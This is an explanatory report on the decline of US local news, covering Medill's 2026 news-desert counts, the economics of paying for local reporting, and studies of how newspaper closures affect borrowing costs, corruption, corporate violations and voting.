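# Local news, fact-checking and the rising volume of AI-generated falsehood

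## What does local verification consist of, and why is it hard to pay for?

Local verification means finding out whether claims about a particular place are true and publishing the answer. Most of these claims are routine, such as whether the water is safe to drink, what the school board voted for, or why the health officer left. An organisation that does this regularly is a local verification institution. In most US counties it is a newspaper, usually a weekly. Elsewhere it may be a public radio station, a small news website or, in a few places, a fact-checking desk, which checks claims that are already circulating.

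Local news organisations were in trouble well before generative AI. *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), from Northwestern University's Medill Local News Initiative, counts 238 US counties with no locally based source of news, which Medill calls "news deserts". Generative AI has since made it very easy to write something plausible about a place that no reporter covers. How much harm that does depends partly on a community's verification capacity, meaning the hours of competent checking and reporting available to it in a given period. Those hours cost money, and it is not obvious to outsiders how they are spent.

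### Following one rumour

Suppose someone posts in a county Facebook group that the commissioners are about to close the only clinic, and by evening a few hundred people have shared the post.

To check a claim that a public clinic has closed, a checker first finds out whether anyone decided to close it. That normally takes a vote by an elected commission or an appointed board, at a meeting with an agenda, so someone needs to have followed the meeting. In Monroe County, Indiana, Dave Askins of The B Square Bulletin, a local news site, did so. Askins (2026), in *Monroe County health board sets Oct. 22 hearing on possible removal*, reported a 5–0 vote to hold a hearing on whether to remove the county's health officer, and noted that the board had disclosed no specific allegations. Two weeks later the officer had resigned. Templeton (2026), in *Health Department remains closed for walk-ins following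 health officer’s resignation*, reported for the local public radio station, in about a hundred words, that the department was still closed to walk-ins. A rumour that week that "the health department has shut" would have been wrong, but only someone who knew about the resignation and the walk-in rule could have explained what had actually happened.

After the meeting, a reporter asks for documents such as the draft budget or the clinic's lease, which show what commissioners are able to do as well as what they say they want. This sometimes takes a formal public-records request, and the reporter then has to wait. The clinic rumour has a close real parallel in Saline County, Kansas. As commissioners there worked on the 2027 budget, a Facebook post urged residents to support the county's home health programme, which dates from 1966. In *Saline County Home Health program's future discussed during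 2027 budget process*, Fierro (2026) explained how the programme works and which insurance it accepts, and reported that the commissioners were arguing about whether other local services already do the same job. One commissioner called that comparison "apples and oranges".

Someone also has to ask the people in charge and decide how far to believe them. In July 2026 the administration of Phebe Hospital in Bong County, Liberia, dismissed reports that the hospital was shutting down. *Liberia* (Khakie, 2026), a story in the Monrovia newspaper The New Dawn, reported both the denial and the reason people were worried, without which the denial would have been accurate but rather misleading. A health workers' union had given the hospital five days to address its grievances or risk losing its staff.

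Then someone publishes the answer, ideally where people who saw the rumour will see it, and corrects the story if it turns out to be wrong. The B Square Bulletin's main menu links to a public log of its errors.

### Reporting and checking are different jobs

Most of the work just described is original reporting, which means finding and recording a fact that no accessible source yet contains by attending events, asking people or obtaining documents. Claim-checking, or fact-checking in the narrow sense, means testing a claim already in circulation against existing evidence. Someone in another state can do this by finding Askins's story the next morning, comparing it with a Facebook post and labeling the post "misleading".

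Someone checking a claim about what a county board intends to do is usually stuck if nobody covered the meeting. They can only rate the claim "unknown" or call the county and start reporting. Claims about national unemployment are easier to check because a government agency publishes the figure every month. County business often leaves only minutes that appear weeks later. A fact-checker can settle some local claims from a desk. A photograph of a flooded high street may turn out to show another town, and an official website may list a clinic's opening hours.

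Readers can easily miss the difference between a reported story and a copied one, because the two look alike on a screen. In July 2026 federally supported health centres stopped treating pupils at school clinics across eight school systems in southwest Virginia. Electric 94.9, a hit-music radio station, posted a one-minute item on the closures, *Federal program operators closing school clinics in Bristol, Washington, and Smyth counties* (2026), and credited another outlet with the original report. Six days later Porter-Nichols (2026), in *School-based health clinics' closure prompts officials to turn to legislators*, described what the Smyth County superintendent had told the school board about the loss. The station's item was useful to its listeners, but the station could not have produced it without the outlet it credited.

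To measure how much local news is copied, Philip Napoli, a public policy professor at Duke University, and colleagues collected a week of stories from the home pages of media outlets in 100 randomly chosen US communities. According to Nieman Lab (2018), only 43% of the stories were original, meaning the outlet had produced them itself, and about 17% were truly local. A follow-up by Napoli and Jessica Mahone, Nieman Lab's *Local newspapers are suffering* (2019), broke down more than 16,000 stories by type of outlet. Newspapers made up roughly a quarter of the outlets but produced almost 60% of the stories that were original, local and about something residents needed to know, such as an emergency or a school decision. Online-only outlets made up a tenth of the sample and produced a tenth of such stories. The data are old and cover a single week, but they explain why so much of the worry about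 local verification is about newspapers.

### A fact that anyone can copy

A reporter who spends three evenings at commission meetings costs the same whether ten people read the story or ten thousand. Once the story is published, anyone can repeat the finding in a sentence for free. Nieman Lab (2009) described news as non-rival, because one person's having it leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, because people can get it without paying for the paper. Economists call such goods public goods, with street lighting as the usual example, and people tend to leave others to pay for them.

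Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2019), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, analysed everything that French news media put online during 2013. Other outlets reproduced a quarter of news stories in under four minutes, and only 33% of the content was original. However, readers partly switched to the outlet that broke the story, so publishers get some return from original reporting. That result may not hold for a county weekly whose story resurfaces on a music station's website, since readers may not know to look for the weekly.

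The benefits of reporting also reach people who never see the story. In Nieman Reports, the media economist James Hamilton estimated the return on a $487,000 Washington Post investigation of shootings by the city's police. Fatal shootings fell from 12 to 4 the following year. US regulators value a statistical life at $9.2 million, so eight lives come to $73.6 million. After subtracting about $4.2 million for extra police training, each dollar the Post spent produced over $140 in net benefits in the first year. Hamilton generously attributes the whole fall to the newspaper, although the police chief also credited it. This was also a prize-winning project at a large paper, and a typical week of county coverage should not be expected to return as much. Even if the figure is far too high, people still benefit without crediting the newspaper. Hamilton told ProMarket that people who avoid being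 shot don't thank the Post for it.

Some of the benefit of local reporting comes from deterring misconduct. Hidden Brain (2018), a public radio programme, discussed research suggesting that newspapers work more like police departments than consumer products. Officials who expect a reporter to read their contracts have a reason to keep them honest, and the whole town benefits, including people who don't subscribe. *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*, published by Rebuild Local News, a group that campaigns for local news funding, relies on a theoretical version of this argument by the economists Andrea Prat and David Strömberg, in which less media coverage makes local government less efficient. But when deterrence works, the publisher has no story to sell. *How Big Is the Local Reporting Gap and Who Will Fill It?*, a chapter of a 2011 report by the US Federal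 Communications Commission, quotes the internet scholar Clay Shirky, who described this kind of reporting as going down to city hall "again today, just in case". The chapter lists about 91,000 counties, municipalities, townships, school systems and special districts that someone might watch, and estimates that covering them all would take about 50,000 reporters.

### The small-town problem, and what advertising did about it

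A local reporter costs about $53,000 a year, according to the chapter's figures. Fewer than one in five Americans pay for any news at all, according to surveys that the Medill Local News Initiative cites. If one in five adults paid for the local paper in a county of 5,000 adults, which is a generous assumption, each of the 1,000 subscribers would have to pay $53 a year to employ one reporter, before the cost of an editor, printing or rent. In a city of 500,000 adults, the same reporter would cost each subscriber 53 cents a year. A city has more to cover, but a county commission meeting takes about as long to attend whether the county has 5,000 people or 500,000.

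New outlets have mostly opened where funding is easier to find. Digital news sites are almost entirely in metropolitan areas (Medill Local News Initiative, *The State of Local News 2025*, 2025), while news deserts tend to be rural (Kennedy, *Digital startups are a bright spot*, 2025). Many rural communities are losing potential advertisers and have few philanthropists to turn to (Murray, *Rural journalism fights for survival*, 2026).

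For most of the twentieth century, advertisers covered the gap. A newspaper attracted readers with sports results, comics and county news, then sold their attention to shops and car dealers. Attention, unlike news, is a private good, because a publisher can refuse the back page to anyone who doesn't pay for it. In a town with one paper, advertisers had few other ways to reach customers, so the paper could charge high prices. The profits paid for a reporter at the commission even if few people read the stories.

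That arrangement depended on advertisers needing the local paper, and online they don't. In the FCC chapter's example, a resident of Toledo, Ohio, who reads national stories on Yahoo News is likely to see local advertisements, though Yahoo reports nothing about Toledo. Online advertising rates were also low. A site with two million page views a month and three advertisements on each page earned about $15,000. At the same rates, the 73,408 page views of Toledo's fourth-ranked site would have earned roughly $555. Search engines and social networks have since taken most of the digital advertising market, partly because they know so much about their users.

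The best evidence on whether readers could make up the difference comes from *What do news readers want?* (Martin, Pfiffer and Vasserman, 2026), which uses four years of web traffic and digital subscription records from a daily newspaper in a large US city. The site allows non-subscribers a few free articles, then blocks the next one with an offer to subscribe. Readers can't see how many free articles they have left, so which article triggers the block is close to random, and comparing blocked readers with similar unblocked ones shows which articles people will pay for. Readers valued the average local news article at about double the average entertainment article, contrary to sceptics' long-standing argument that readers want entertainment and put up with politics.

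At one metropolitan newspaper, an additional reporter on any beat, from health to sport, would bring in less digital subscription revenue than the reporter's estimated salary. The estimated subsidy needed for one more investigative article is about $11,000, rising past $100,000 per article by the fifty-fifth. These estimates come from a single paper and leave out print subscriptions, but a much smaller paper has fewer readers over whom to spread the same salary.

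### Fragile is not the same as small

Fragility is the chance that a modest shock ends the service, and it calls for different remedies than small size does. Suppose an invented weekly takes in $300,000 a year and spends $290,000, including $30,000 on newsprint, while an invented website takes in $100,000 and spends $70,000. The Medill Local News Initiative reports that over the past year the price of newsprint rose nearly 18% and newspaper revenue fell about 5%. Those changes would turn the weekly's $10,000 surplus into a loss of about $10,400. The website buys no newsprint, so if its revenue also fell 5%, it would still have a $25,000 surplus. It is a third of the weekly's size and much less fragile, although it has only one reporter and would be vulnerable if that person fell ill.

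The shocks that close local papers are often ordinary, such as an owner retiring without finding a buyer. Poynter (2025), the journalism institute's news site, reported that most of the previous year's closures hit smaller chains and independent owners. Larger companies also close papers, as Paddock Publications did with more than a dozen in Illinois in June 2026. Dick Tofel, a consultant who co-founded the investigative newsroom ProPublica, expects an "enormous number of failures" soon after a recession starts.

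An outlet can also survive while covering very little. The Southern Illinoisan has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Molly Parker, a former reporter at the paper, says of the outlying counties that "no one's getting there routinely". With this staff, the paper would be short of capacity to verify claims even if its finances were secure.

### What counts as fabrication

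Fabrication means inventing an event, a quotation, a person, an image or a news outlet and presenting it as real. It differs from error, where a reporter tries to get something right and fails, and from spin, where someone arranges true facts to mislead. In the clinic case, a story that gives the wrong date for the hearing contains an error. A commissioner who calls the clinic "underused" without mentioning that the county halved its opening hours is spinning. A fabricated story might quote a nonexistent clinic director announcing a closure that nobody has proposed. It might appear on a website made to look like the county newspaper's.

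Reported material is fabricated if the thing it describes doesn't exist, regardless of intent. Language models sometimes produce false or unsupported statements as if they were fact, which researchers call hallucination. A hallucinated quotation is therefore fabricated even if an editor publishes it in good faith.

Fabrication is awkward to check because there is nothing to look up. An error usually has a source that a checker can consult again, and spin contains facts that a checker can put back in context. If a post describes an invented meeting, the checker has to establish that the meeting never happened. The county clerk can confirm that on a weekday morning, but when the post is spreading on a Sunday night, the people most likely to know are the reporters who cover the county commission.

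## How much local reporting has been lost?

No official statistic shows how many reporters cover each US county commission. The usual substitute is the count of news outlets that the Medill Local News Initiative publishes every autumn. Its October 2026 report lists 238 news deserts, 26 more than a year earlier. That was the largest one-year rise in at least five years, according to Medill's *Local news deserts skyrocket as newspaper closures escalate, even as startups emerge* (2026). Medill also found that 170 newspapers closed or merged with another paper between July 2025 and August 2026. About 5,400 remain, 40% fewer than in 2004.

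| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Counties with no local news source | 213 in the press release, 212 in the full report | 238 |
| Newspapers closed or merged | 136 in the press release, 148 in the full report | 170 |
| Newspapers remaining | 5,419 | about 5,400 |
| Newspapers sold to a new owner | 243 | about 425 |
| Fall in newspaper web traffic over four years | more than 45% | 50% |
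| Start-ups over about five years | more than 300 | 287 |

The 2026 sales figure comes from Fischer (2026), *Local TV's chokehold makes newspapers look competitive*, on the news site Axios. The 50% fall in web traffic comes from Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). The four-year period comes from 久遠 (2026), *米国のニュース砂漠、1年で26郡増加で238郡に 新聞170紙が閉鎖・統合*, on a Japanese trade site. Medill based its 2025 traffic estimate on the 100 largest newspapers that the analytics company Comscore tracks, so it provides little information about rural weeklies. Only 11 of the 100 gained readers. Tim Franklin, who founded the Medill project, dates the decline to 2022, when Facebook began playing down news. Kennedy reported that Franklin also blames AI search, which keeps readers on Google's page.

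### Did closures really speed up?

The 2025 press release lists 213 counties with no news source and 1,524 with one, while the full 2025 report lists 212 and 1,525. Adding 26 gives 238 only with the report's figure of 212. Most likely the researchers found an outlet in one county that they had listed as having none. Small corrections like this are normal when a team checks 3,144 counties, but they make it risky to compare one year's number from a press release with the next year's from a report.

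The closures are harder to compare. The latest figure of 170 is 25% higher than the 136 in the 2025 press release and 15% higher than the 148 in the full report. Fischer makes the second comparison, in which both figures include mergers. But the 170 papers disappeared over fourteen months, from July 2025 to August 2026, or about 12.1 a month. If the earlier 148 disappeared within twelve months, the rate then was 12.3 a month, and the pace of closures did not rise.

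The 2025 report describes its period as "the past year", but its rate of a little more than two papers a week would fit a longer period. If that period was also fourteen months, the 15% rise is real. The two periods may overlap, because the 2025 report includes the Wasatch Wave, a Utah weekly that closed in July 2025, the first month of the 2026 count.

The total number of papers also doesn't match the reported losses. Medill counted 5,419 papers at the end of September 2025 and about 5,400 a year later, although most of the 170 losses fell in between. Start-ups can't explain the difference, because there were only 75 in the past year and most start-ups are digital. Either the researchers added papers they had previously missed, or the newer total is only approximate.

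The jump in news deserts is much harder to explain away. The number rose by six counties the previous year, and two extra months would not turn six into 26. Medill also included commercial television newsrooms for the first time in 2026, which should, if anything, have lowered the number of news deserts. A likelier explanation is that so many counties were already down to one paper that a closure which would once have left a county with a competitor now leaves it with nothing.

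### What a county count leaves out

To decide what counts as a newspaper, Medill's researchers start with state press associations' membership lists and industry directories. When they can, they also read several editions to check that the paper covers local government meetings. They exclude shoppers (free papers consisting mostly of advertisements), community newsletters, monthlies, and zoned editions with very little news about the county.

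Medill's researchers apply similar tests online. Patch, a national network, has more than 11,000 local sites, too many to read by hand, so the researchers wrote a program to collect the ten latest stories from each. A site passed if at least two of the ten were original and less than a month old. Only 535 Patch sites made it into the 2025 database. Medill also excludes AI content farms, websites that publish mostly AI-generated articles with little human oversight and no clear disclosure. A county whose only "news site" is one of these still counts as a news desert.

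The test is pass or fail, so a weekly with one reporter counts the same as a metropolitan daily. It also treats all counties equally, whatever their size or system of government. Kennedy, a journalism professor at Northeastern University, objects that this method doesn't work in Massachusetts. Medill's 2025 map shows no news deserts there, but the state has little county government left. Its 351 cities and towns handle public business, each with its own council or select board, school committee and police department. One town may have a strong news outlet while the next has none. Kennedy accepts that the method may suit much of the rest of the country.

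Suburban losses are also hard to see on a county map, because a suburb can lose the only paper that covered its council without the county becoming a news desert. Almost 70% of the roughly 3,500 newspapers that disappeared between 2005 and 2025 were in predominantly urban counties, according to the Medill Local News Initiative. Columbus, Ohio, lost more than 45 papers, or 74% of its total. Near Boston, the Gannett chain merged most of its suburban papers into a single website, Wicked Local.

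Counting lost papers can also make a place look worse off than it is. Minneapolis is among the five metropolitan areas that have lost the most newspapers since 2005. Yet *A healthy degree of vitality* (Culpepper, 2026) described a "rich local news ecosystem" in the Twin Cities, which still have the Minnesota Star Tribune, a strong public radio organisation and local television. People in a county with no local news outlet may also hear news from outside it. Public radio signals, including those from repeaters that relay another station's programmes, reach 82% of news deserts, though Congress has since ended the federal money that many stations relied on. A signal from two counties away is useful in a flood, but it doesn't provide a reporter to cover the local school board.

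Poynter wrote in 2025 that 50 million people had been left in news deserts, but Medill's 50 million includes everyone in the 1,525 counties that still had one news source, usually a weekly. Far fewer people had no source at all.

### Fewer people at the papers that remain

Between 2005 and 2025 the number of newspapers fell by about 40%. Newspaper employment fell by three-quarters, from 365,460 jobs in 2005 to 91,550 in 2024, or from about 41 jobs per paper to 17. Many of those jobs were in printing, delivery and advertising sales, so the total is a poor guide to how many reporters were lost.

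The United States had nearly 42,000 journalists across all kinds of media in 2024, about 7% fewer than the year before. Newspapers employed 29% of them, or roughly 12,000, which is a little over two per paper. Large dailies employ many more than that, so a lot of weeklies probably have one reporter or none, although an owner who writes the whole paper may not appear in a count of employees. Digital publishers cut more than 1,800 journalist jobs between 2023 and 2024, and newspapers cut more than 1,200, so journalists who lost newspaper jobs weren't simply moving online. Television and radio together added about 500.

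The Local Journalist Index, which Rebuild Local News produces with the journalist database company Muck Rack, tries to measure reporting capacity directly in each county. *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (Rebuild Local News, 2026) classifies 70% of counties as "severely undercovered." By comparison, Medill counts under 8% of counties as news deserts, and a little over half are either news deserts or have a single news source.

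A county with two weeklies but only one reporter between them is adequately served by Medill's count of outlets but short of reporters by the index. The 70% figure depends on where the index's makers set the threshold for "severely". Rebuild Local News lobbies for public money for local reporters, so it has an interest in a large number, but it has made the full dataset available to other researchers, who can try different thresholds. The number of reporters is the better guide for a resident who wants to know whether anyone will check a rumour about the clinic.

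### Why the papers closed

Publishers who closed papers in 2025 gave fairly ordinary reasons. Four Minnesota papers closed in May because their combined revenue didn't cover their expenses. The 136-year-old Wasatch Wave closed when its owners retired. The Aurelia Star in Iowa shut after the county board of supervisors voted not to use it for public notices, the legal announcements that governments pay newspapers to print. Small papers depend on this income, which is uncomfortable when they also report on the governments that pay it.

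Costs also rose sharply in 2026. Newsprint prices rose about five times as fast as general inflation, partly because US mills had closed or stopped making newsprint. By April only one American producer remained. Fuel became more expensive too. Falling revenue, caused largely by slumping print advertising and slower growth in digital income, is probably the bigger problem for most papers. The invented weekly in the previous section lost $15,000 in revenue and paid $5,400 more for newsprint.

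The ten largest newspaper companies own almost a quarter of US papers but accounted for less than 10% of the closures, according to Fischer. Midsize private chains accounted for more than 40% and smaller independent owners for roughly a third. A large chain can move printing to another state or merge two newsrooms before it has to shut a paper, while a family that owns one weekly has fewer options.

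In late summer 2026, the large chains McClatchy, Lee Enterprises and USA Today Co. (formerly Gannett) made severe layoffs at their papers, including dailies. Closure counts don't include layoffs, even those that leave nobody to cover the county commission. Dick Tofel, the consultant who expects many failures in a recession, also thinks metropolitan papers owned by financial firms are "headed out of business" because of how those firms run them. Without a recession, he expects a "slow bleed".

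### Southern Illinois

Illinois lost 30 newspapers in the fourteen months to August 2026, about 18% of the national total and twice as many as Iowa, which lost the second most. All 30 were small or medium-sized. Paddock Publications' closures in June, including Monday's Pub in Anna, account for over 40% of the state's losses.

Paddock is employee-owned, unlike the owners people usually blame for newspaper closures. Only a year earlier, Medill had named Paddock's main paper, the Daily Herald in suburban Chicago, one of twelve "bright spots" that were growing despite the industry's troubles. A publisher can do reasonably well near a big city and still be unable to keep small-town weeklies going.

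The closures left five counties with essentially no local journalism, along a 130-mile stretch from Alexander County in the west to Edwards County in the east. The closest replacement is the Southern Illinoisan, the regional paper in Marion. It has three news reporters, fewer than one for each of the five counties, and two sports reporters. It publishes online every day and prints three editions a week.

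The timing was also bad because Illinois held statewide elections in November 2026. The Medill Local News Initiative notes that reporters from the forerunner of the Chicago Tribune followed Abraham Lincoln's debates around the state in the 1850s. Regional dailies no longer have the staff to cover campaigns extensively that far from their main readership. Molly Parker, the former Southern Illinoisan reporter, now teaches at Southern Illinois University. She and Julia Rendleman, a photography professor, have started a reporting lab there that sends students to the counties that lack coverage. A grant has also helped launch a nonprofit, Southern Illinois Source, to report on the region.

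Some of these losses would have been hard to predict from the county's finances or a national trend. The region's papers were already weak, but so many counties lost their papers at once because the papers shared an owner. Medill's map shows no difference between a county with one independent weekly and a county with one chain-owned weekly, though the chain-owned paper can close because of a decision about a dozen others.

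### Where new outlets open

Medill found 75 local news start-ups in the past year, less than half the number of papers that closed or merged. The Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) gives a total of 287 start-ups between 2022 and 2026. The previous year's report found that just under 80% of recent start-ups were digital.

More than 90% of digital-only local news sites are in metropolitan counties, and the counties that have them tend to be richer and better educated than average. News deserts, by contrast, had a median household income of about $61,600 in 2025, compared with $77,700 nationally, and nearly 80% of them were in predominantly rural counties. On average, fewer than half of their residents could get the fastest fixed internet connections, which also makes it harder for publishers to avoid the cost of print by publishing only online.

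There are exceptions, such as the Grainger County Journal in Tennessee and the La Conner Community News in Washington state, both printed newspapers that opened in 2025. Two papers are limited evidence that a website isn't always the obvious way to restart local news in a small place.

So start-ups don't make up for closures, even where the numbers are similar. A new site in a city that already has a daily, a public radio station and four television newsrooms adds something for readers there, but it doesn't help readers in Alexander County.

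### Television

Local television reaches places that have lost their newspapers, but there are far fewer newsrooms than channels. Medill counts 678 commercial television newsrooms in the country, treating stations that share a newsroom and broadcast the same coverage as one. The ten largest owners control 75% of them. Gray Media has 124, Nexstar 107 and Sinclair 70. At least ten newsrooms disappeared through mergers in 2026 before Medill's report came out in October.

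More newsrooms may merge. Nexstar completed its $6.2 billion purchase of a rival, Tegna, in March 2026, but lawsuits from state attorneys general and the satellite company DirecTV have held up the integration. Of Tegna's 48 newsrooms, 33 are in areas where Nexstar already operates, so Nexstar could combine many of them.

Local News Initiative's *Consolidation City* (2026) reported that Circle City Broadcasting, which already owned one Indianapolis station, took over another, WRTV, in March and immediately laid off most of WRTV's staff of about 60. Nexstar owns the city's Fox and CBS stations. Buying Tegna would add the NBC station, though Nexstar has agreed to sell it.

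Nexstar's managers in the city argue that sharing a newsroom helps. CJ Hoyt, news director of the Fox station, said the merger with the CBS station lets it cover more than anyone else in the market. But Tracey Compton, a Poynter Institute public editor for the city's news organisations, hears complaints from viewers that the news is repetitive. Neither account is conclusive, but University of Delaware researchers found duplicated content in 39% of US television markets as early as 2019.

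Losing a second newsroom makes local claims harder to check, even if the first newsroom grows. Two stations that send their own reporters to the same council meeting can catch each other's mistakes, and a viewer who doubts one can watch the other. When both stations broadcast the same report, the viewer has only one account of the meeting.

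## What happens to a community when its reporters go?

The city of Bell, a suburb of Los Angeles, lost its local newspaper in the late 1990s. Its town manager's salary rose from $72,000 in 1993 to $787,637 in 2010, when the typical household there made about $30,000. Residents had long wondered how their officials could afford to live so well, and an activist, Christina Garcia, said that many of them had tried and failed to interest the media. Los Angeles Times reporters looked into the salaries in July 2010. Two months later prosecutors charged eight officials, alleging that they had stolen $5.5 million of public money.

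*Financing dies in darkness* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) uses Bell to illustrate what can go wrong without a local paper. But one city isn't enough to show that the missing paper made the difference, because officials also steal in towns that have newspapers. To find the effect of closures, researchers have to compare many places that lost a paper with places that kept one.

### How the comparison works

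Gao and colleagues, finance researchers, made that comparison for the interest local governments pay when they borrow. Cities, counties and school districts borrow by selling bonds. Lenders want a higher return, or yield, if they suspect that a government wastes money or if they can't tell what it is doing. The sample had 204 counties that lost a daily newspaper between 1996 and 2015 and 1,062 that had a daily and lost none.

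The method is called difference-in-differences. Interest rates were falling everywhere, including in the counties that lost a paper. The average yield on new bonds in those counties fell by 0.491 percentage points, from 4.047% before the closures to 3.556% from three years after the closure onwards. For bonds from the same states and years in counties without a closure, the average yield fell by 0.536 points, from 4.062% to 3.526%. The estimated effect of the closures is the difference, an increase in yields of 0.045 percentage points, or 4.5 basis points.

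After adjusting for other differences between the bonds and the counties, Gao and colleagues estimated the effect at 5.5 basis points for new bonds and 6.4 for bonds already being traded. The effect was about ten basis points for revenue bonds, which governments repay from a particular project's income and which are easier to misuse.

Campaigners often quote the study's figure of $650,000 in extra interest per bond issue, which assumes an increase of ten basis points on a $65 million issue over ten years. An increase of 5.5 basis points would add about $360,000. With the same increase, a county borrowing $5 million would pay less than $30,000 extra over the decade, roughly half the annual cost of one local reporter.

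Rebuild Local News, a campaign group, estimated the extra borrowing costs nationally at $1.1 billion by applying a premium of 8.6 basis points to the share of each state's population living in news deserts. However, Gao and colleagues left out the 1,863 counties that had no daily newspaper at any time in their sample, most of them small and sparsely populated. Many of today's news deserts are probably among them, so the $1.1 billion is largely an extrapolation to places the researchers didn't study.

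### Papers may close in places that are already declining

The two groups of counties can differ, but difference-in-differences assumes that their outcomes would have moved in parallel if no paper had closed. Suppose a county's largest factory shuts. Shops stop advertising and the newspaper folds. Tax revenue also falls, so lenders charge the county more. A researcher using this method would then attribute the higher borrowing costs to the newspaper's closure, when the factory's closure caused them.

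To test for this, Gao and colleagues compared each county that lost a paper with a neighbour of similar population that still had one, since a regional slump should hurt both. Yields still rose by 7.3 basis points more in the county that lost its paper. A closure raised yields by 10.3 basis points in counties with few newspapers but had no significant effect in counties with many, although an economic slump should have raised yields in both. The counties that lost papers also had slightly higher incomes and slightly faster job growth than the others, so they weren't obviously in decline. None of this rules out a shock confined to one small county, such as the factory, but it makes a general economic explanation much less likely.

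Their other test used Craigslist, a mostly free classified advertising website that opened in different parts of the country at different times. Its arrival cut newspapers' income without directly changing lenders' opinion of the local council. Gao and colleagues estimated that it raised the chance of a closure by about ten percentage points, and that the closures it caused raised yields by four to six basis points.

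Another study of Craigslist reveals a weakness in that test. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2025) examines Craigslist's effect on newspapers between 1995 and 2010. Their 2021 working paper found no significant effect on the number of papers, but substantial job cuts at the papers that survived. If those papers also watched the council less closely, some of the damage that Gao and colleagues attribute to closures came from job cuts.

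The two teams also counted differently. Of the 296 papers that dropped out of Gao and colleagues' data, 152 were still open but had cut back to publishing fewer than four days a week. Gao and colleagues say leaving these out makes no significant difference to their main result.

### What governments and companies do with less scrutiny

Higher yields show that lenders were more worried, and Gao and colleagues also looked for signs that the worry was justified. After a newspaper closed, government wages rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of all wages in the county, or about $1.4 million in the median county. The number of government employees rose by about four per 1,000 residents, and the deficit by about $53 per resident. Some residents may well have wanted a larger government, but the rise in advance refundings, which refinance old bonds early and almost always lose money, is harder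 to defend.

Researchers writing in the Columbia Journalism Review made the same kind of comparison of corruption across US federal court districts, and reported that corruption rose after a district lost a newspaper. They found the same pattern in Brazil, which lost 65 dailies between 2011 and 2021. Corruption that nobody discovers doesn't appear in court records, so if newspapers help uncover it, this method would tend to understate the effect.

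Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) provide the best evidence on companies in *When the local newspaper leaves town*. They examined penalties that federal agencies imposed on 10,647 workplaces belonging to large public companies, including factories, shops and mines. Between 2003 and 2015, 33 daily newspapers closed in 49 counties containing 1,357 of these workplaces. This count excludes mergers and papers that only began publishing less often. In the three years after a closure, violations at nearby workplaces rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, compared with workplaces where no paper had closed.

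Heese and colleagues found that the increase in corporate misconduct after a local newspaper closed was concentrated in counties with only one newspaper and among the companies that the press wrote about most. A general decline in the local economy or in law enforcement should also have affected companies that got little coverage. There was reason to expect closures to have no effect, because local papers depend on local companies for advertising, and earlier researchers had found that papers write more favourably about companies that buy it. In one well-known case, the local press was reluctant to criticise the chemical company DuPont, the area's largest employer, over its emissions of a toxic chemical called C8.

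The 15.2% figure is less certain than the direction of the result. An average workplace commits about one recorded violation every six years, so in most years its penalty is zero. To keep those years in the analysis, the researchers took the logarithm of one plus the penalty. With so many zeros, the percentage then depends partly on whether they measure penalties in dollars or thousands of dollars. They report that the result also holds with a method that avoids this problem, but they don't give the size of the effect under that method. Like the corruption research, the study counts only violations that somebody detected. But toxic releases also rose after closures, and companies can release toxic chemicals legally and without penalty.

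### Cuts at papers that stay open

Readers may not notice when a newspaper cuts its reporting. Before Craigslist, classified advertisements brought in an average of 30% of newspapers' revenue, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*. After Craigslist arrived, the papers in Djourelova and colleagues' sample of more than 1,500 dailies cut an average of 1.2 newsroom and management jobs, or 6%. Papers that had employed a classified advertising manager, a sign that they depended on those advertisements, cut 14%. Politics editors lost their jobs more often than sport or entertainment editors. Yet the papers didn't get significantly thinner.

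Mentions of the area's members of Congress and candidates fell by around 30%, while mentions of national party leaders didn't fall.

The cuts also seem to have affected how people voted. Where Craigslist had arrived, fewer people split their ticket by voting for different parties' candidates for different offices in the same election, and ideologically extreme candidates did better. Turnout didn't change. Darr, Hitt and Dunaway (2018), in *Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior*, found a similar decline in split tickets after closures. They compared 66 counties that lost a newspaper between 2009 and 2012 with similar counties in the same states that hadn't, and unlike the finance researchers they included weeklies. They measured split tickets by the gap between Barack Obama's share of a county's 2012 vote and the Democratic Senate candidate's share, which was 1.9 percentage points smaller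 where a paper had closed.

This comparison covered only one election. Many of the counties had no Senate race in 2008, so the researchers couldn't check whether the gap had been the same before the closures. Instead, they looked at 25 counties that lost a paper in 2013 or 2014. If those counties had already had fewer split tickets in 2012, something other than the closures would have been responsible, but they didn't. The sample is small and the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about 0.1 to 3.7 points, but it agrees with the Craigslist result, which came from a different period and method.

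Darr and colleagues also checked whether people in these counties were more likely to vote for president and leave the Senate race blank, as they might if they had stopped hearing about the candidates. They found no significant difference, and tentatively suggest that voters relied on the party label instead. That may make voters worse informed about a particular senator, but it doesn't mean they believed anything false.

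### Where readers go instead

Losing a local paper would matter less if people found another source of local reporting. *Paywalls* (Ang, Moorthy and colleagues, 2026) tracked this switching most closely, although it studied papers that started charging for their websites, not papers that closed. It combined the dates on which 869 US dailies introduced paywalls with browsing records from more than a million households. *An evaluation of online information acquisition in US news deserts* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) used browsing records from millions of Microsoft Edge users in August and September 2021. *Partisanship in Context* (Li and Wagner, 2026) compared people in counties with and without a local newspaper but with otherwise similar features.

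| Study | Local change or difference | National news | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Djourelova and colleagues | Craigslist arrived, 1995–2009 | No increase | No increase in online news, radio or television |
| Ang and colleagues | Local paper introduced a paywall, 2006–2020 | More time on national newspapers' sites | No increase on rival local sites, Patch or Nextdoor |
| Greene and colleagues | County had no local paper, 2021 | More in one of three statistical models | No increase on low-quality sites |
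| Li and Wagner | County had no local paper | Less use of mainstream national media | Stronger partisan use of liberal media, but not of conservative media |

These results may seem to conflict partly because the researchers studied different people. Ang and colleagues included only active internet users who already visited newspaper websites, so it isn't surprising that they moved to another newspaper. Greene and colleagues counted the 25 most visited news sites as national news, whatever their politics, but Li and Wagner might class some of those sites as partisan media. Djourelova and colleagues mostly studied years when fewer people read news online.

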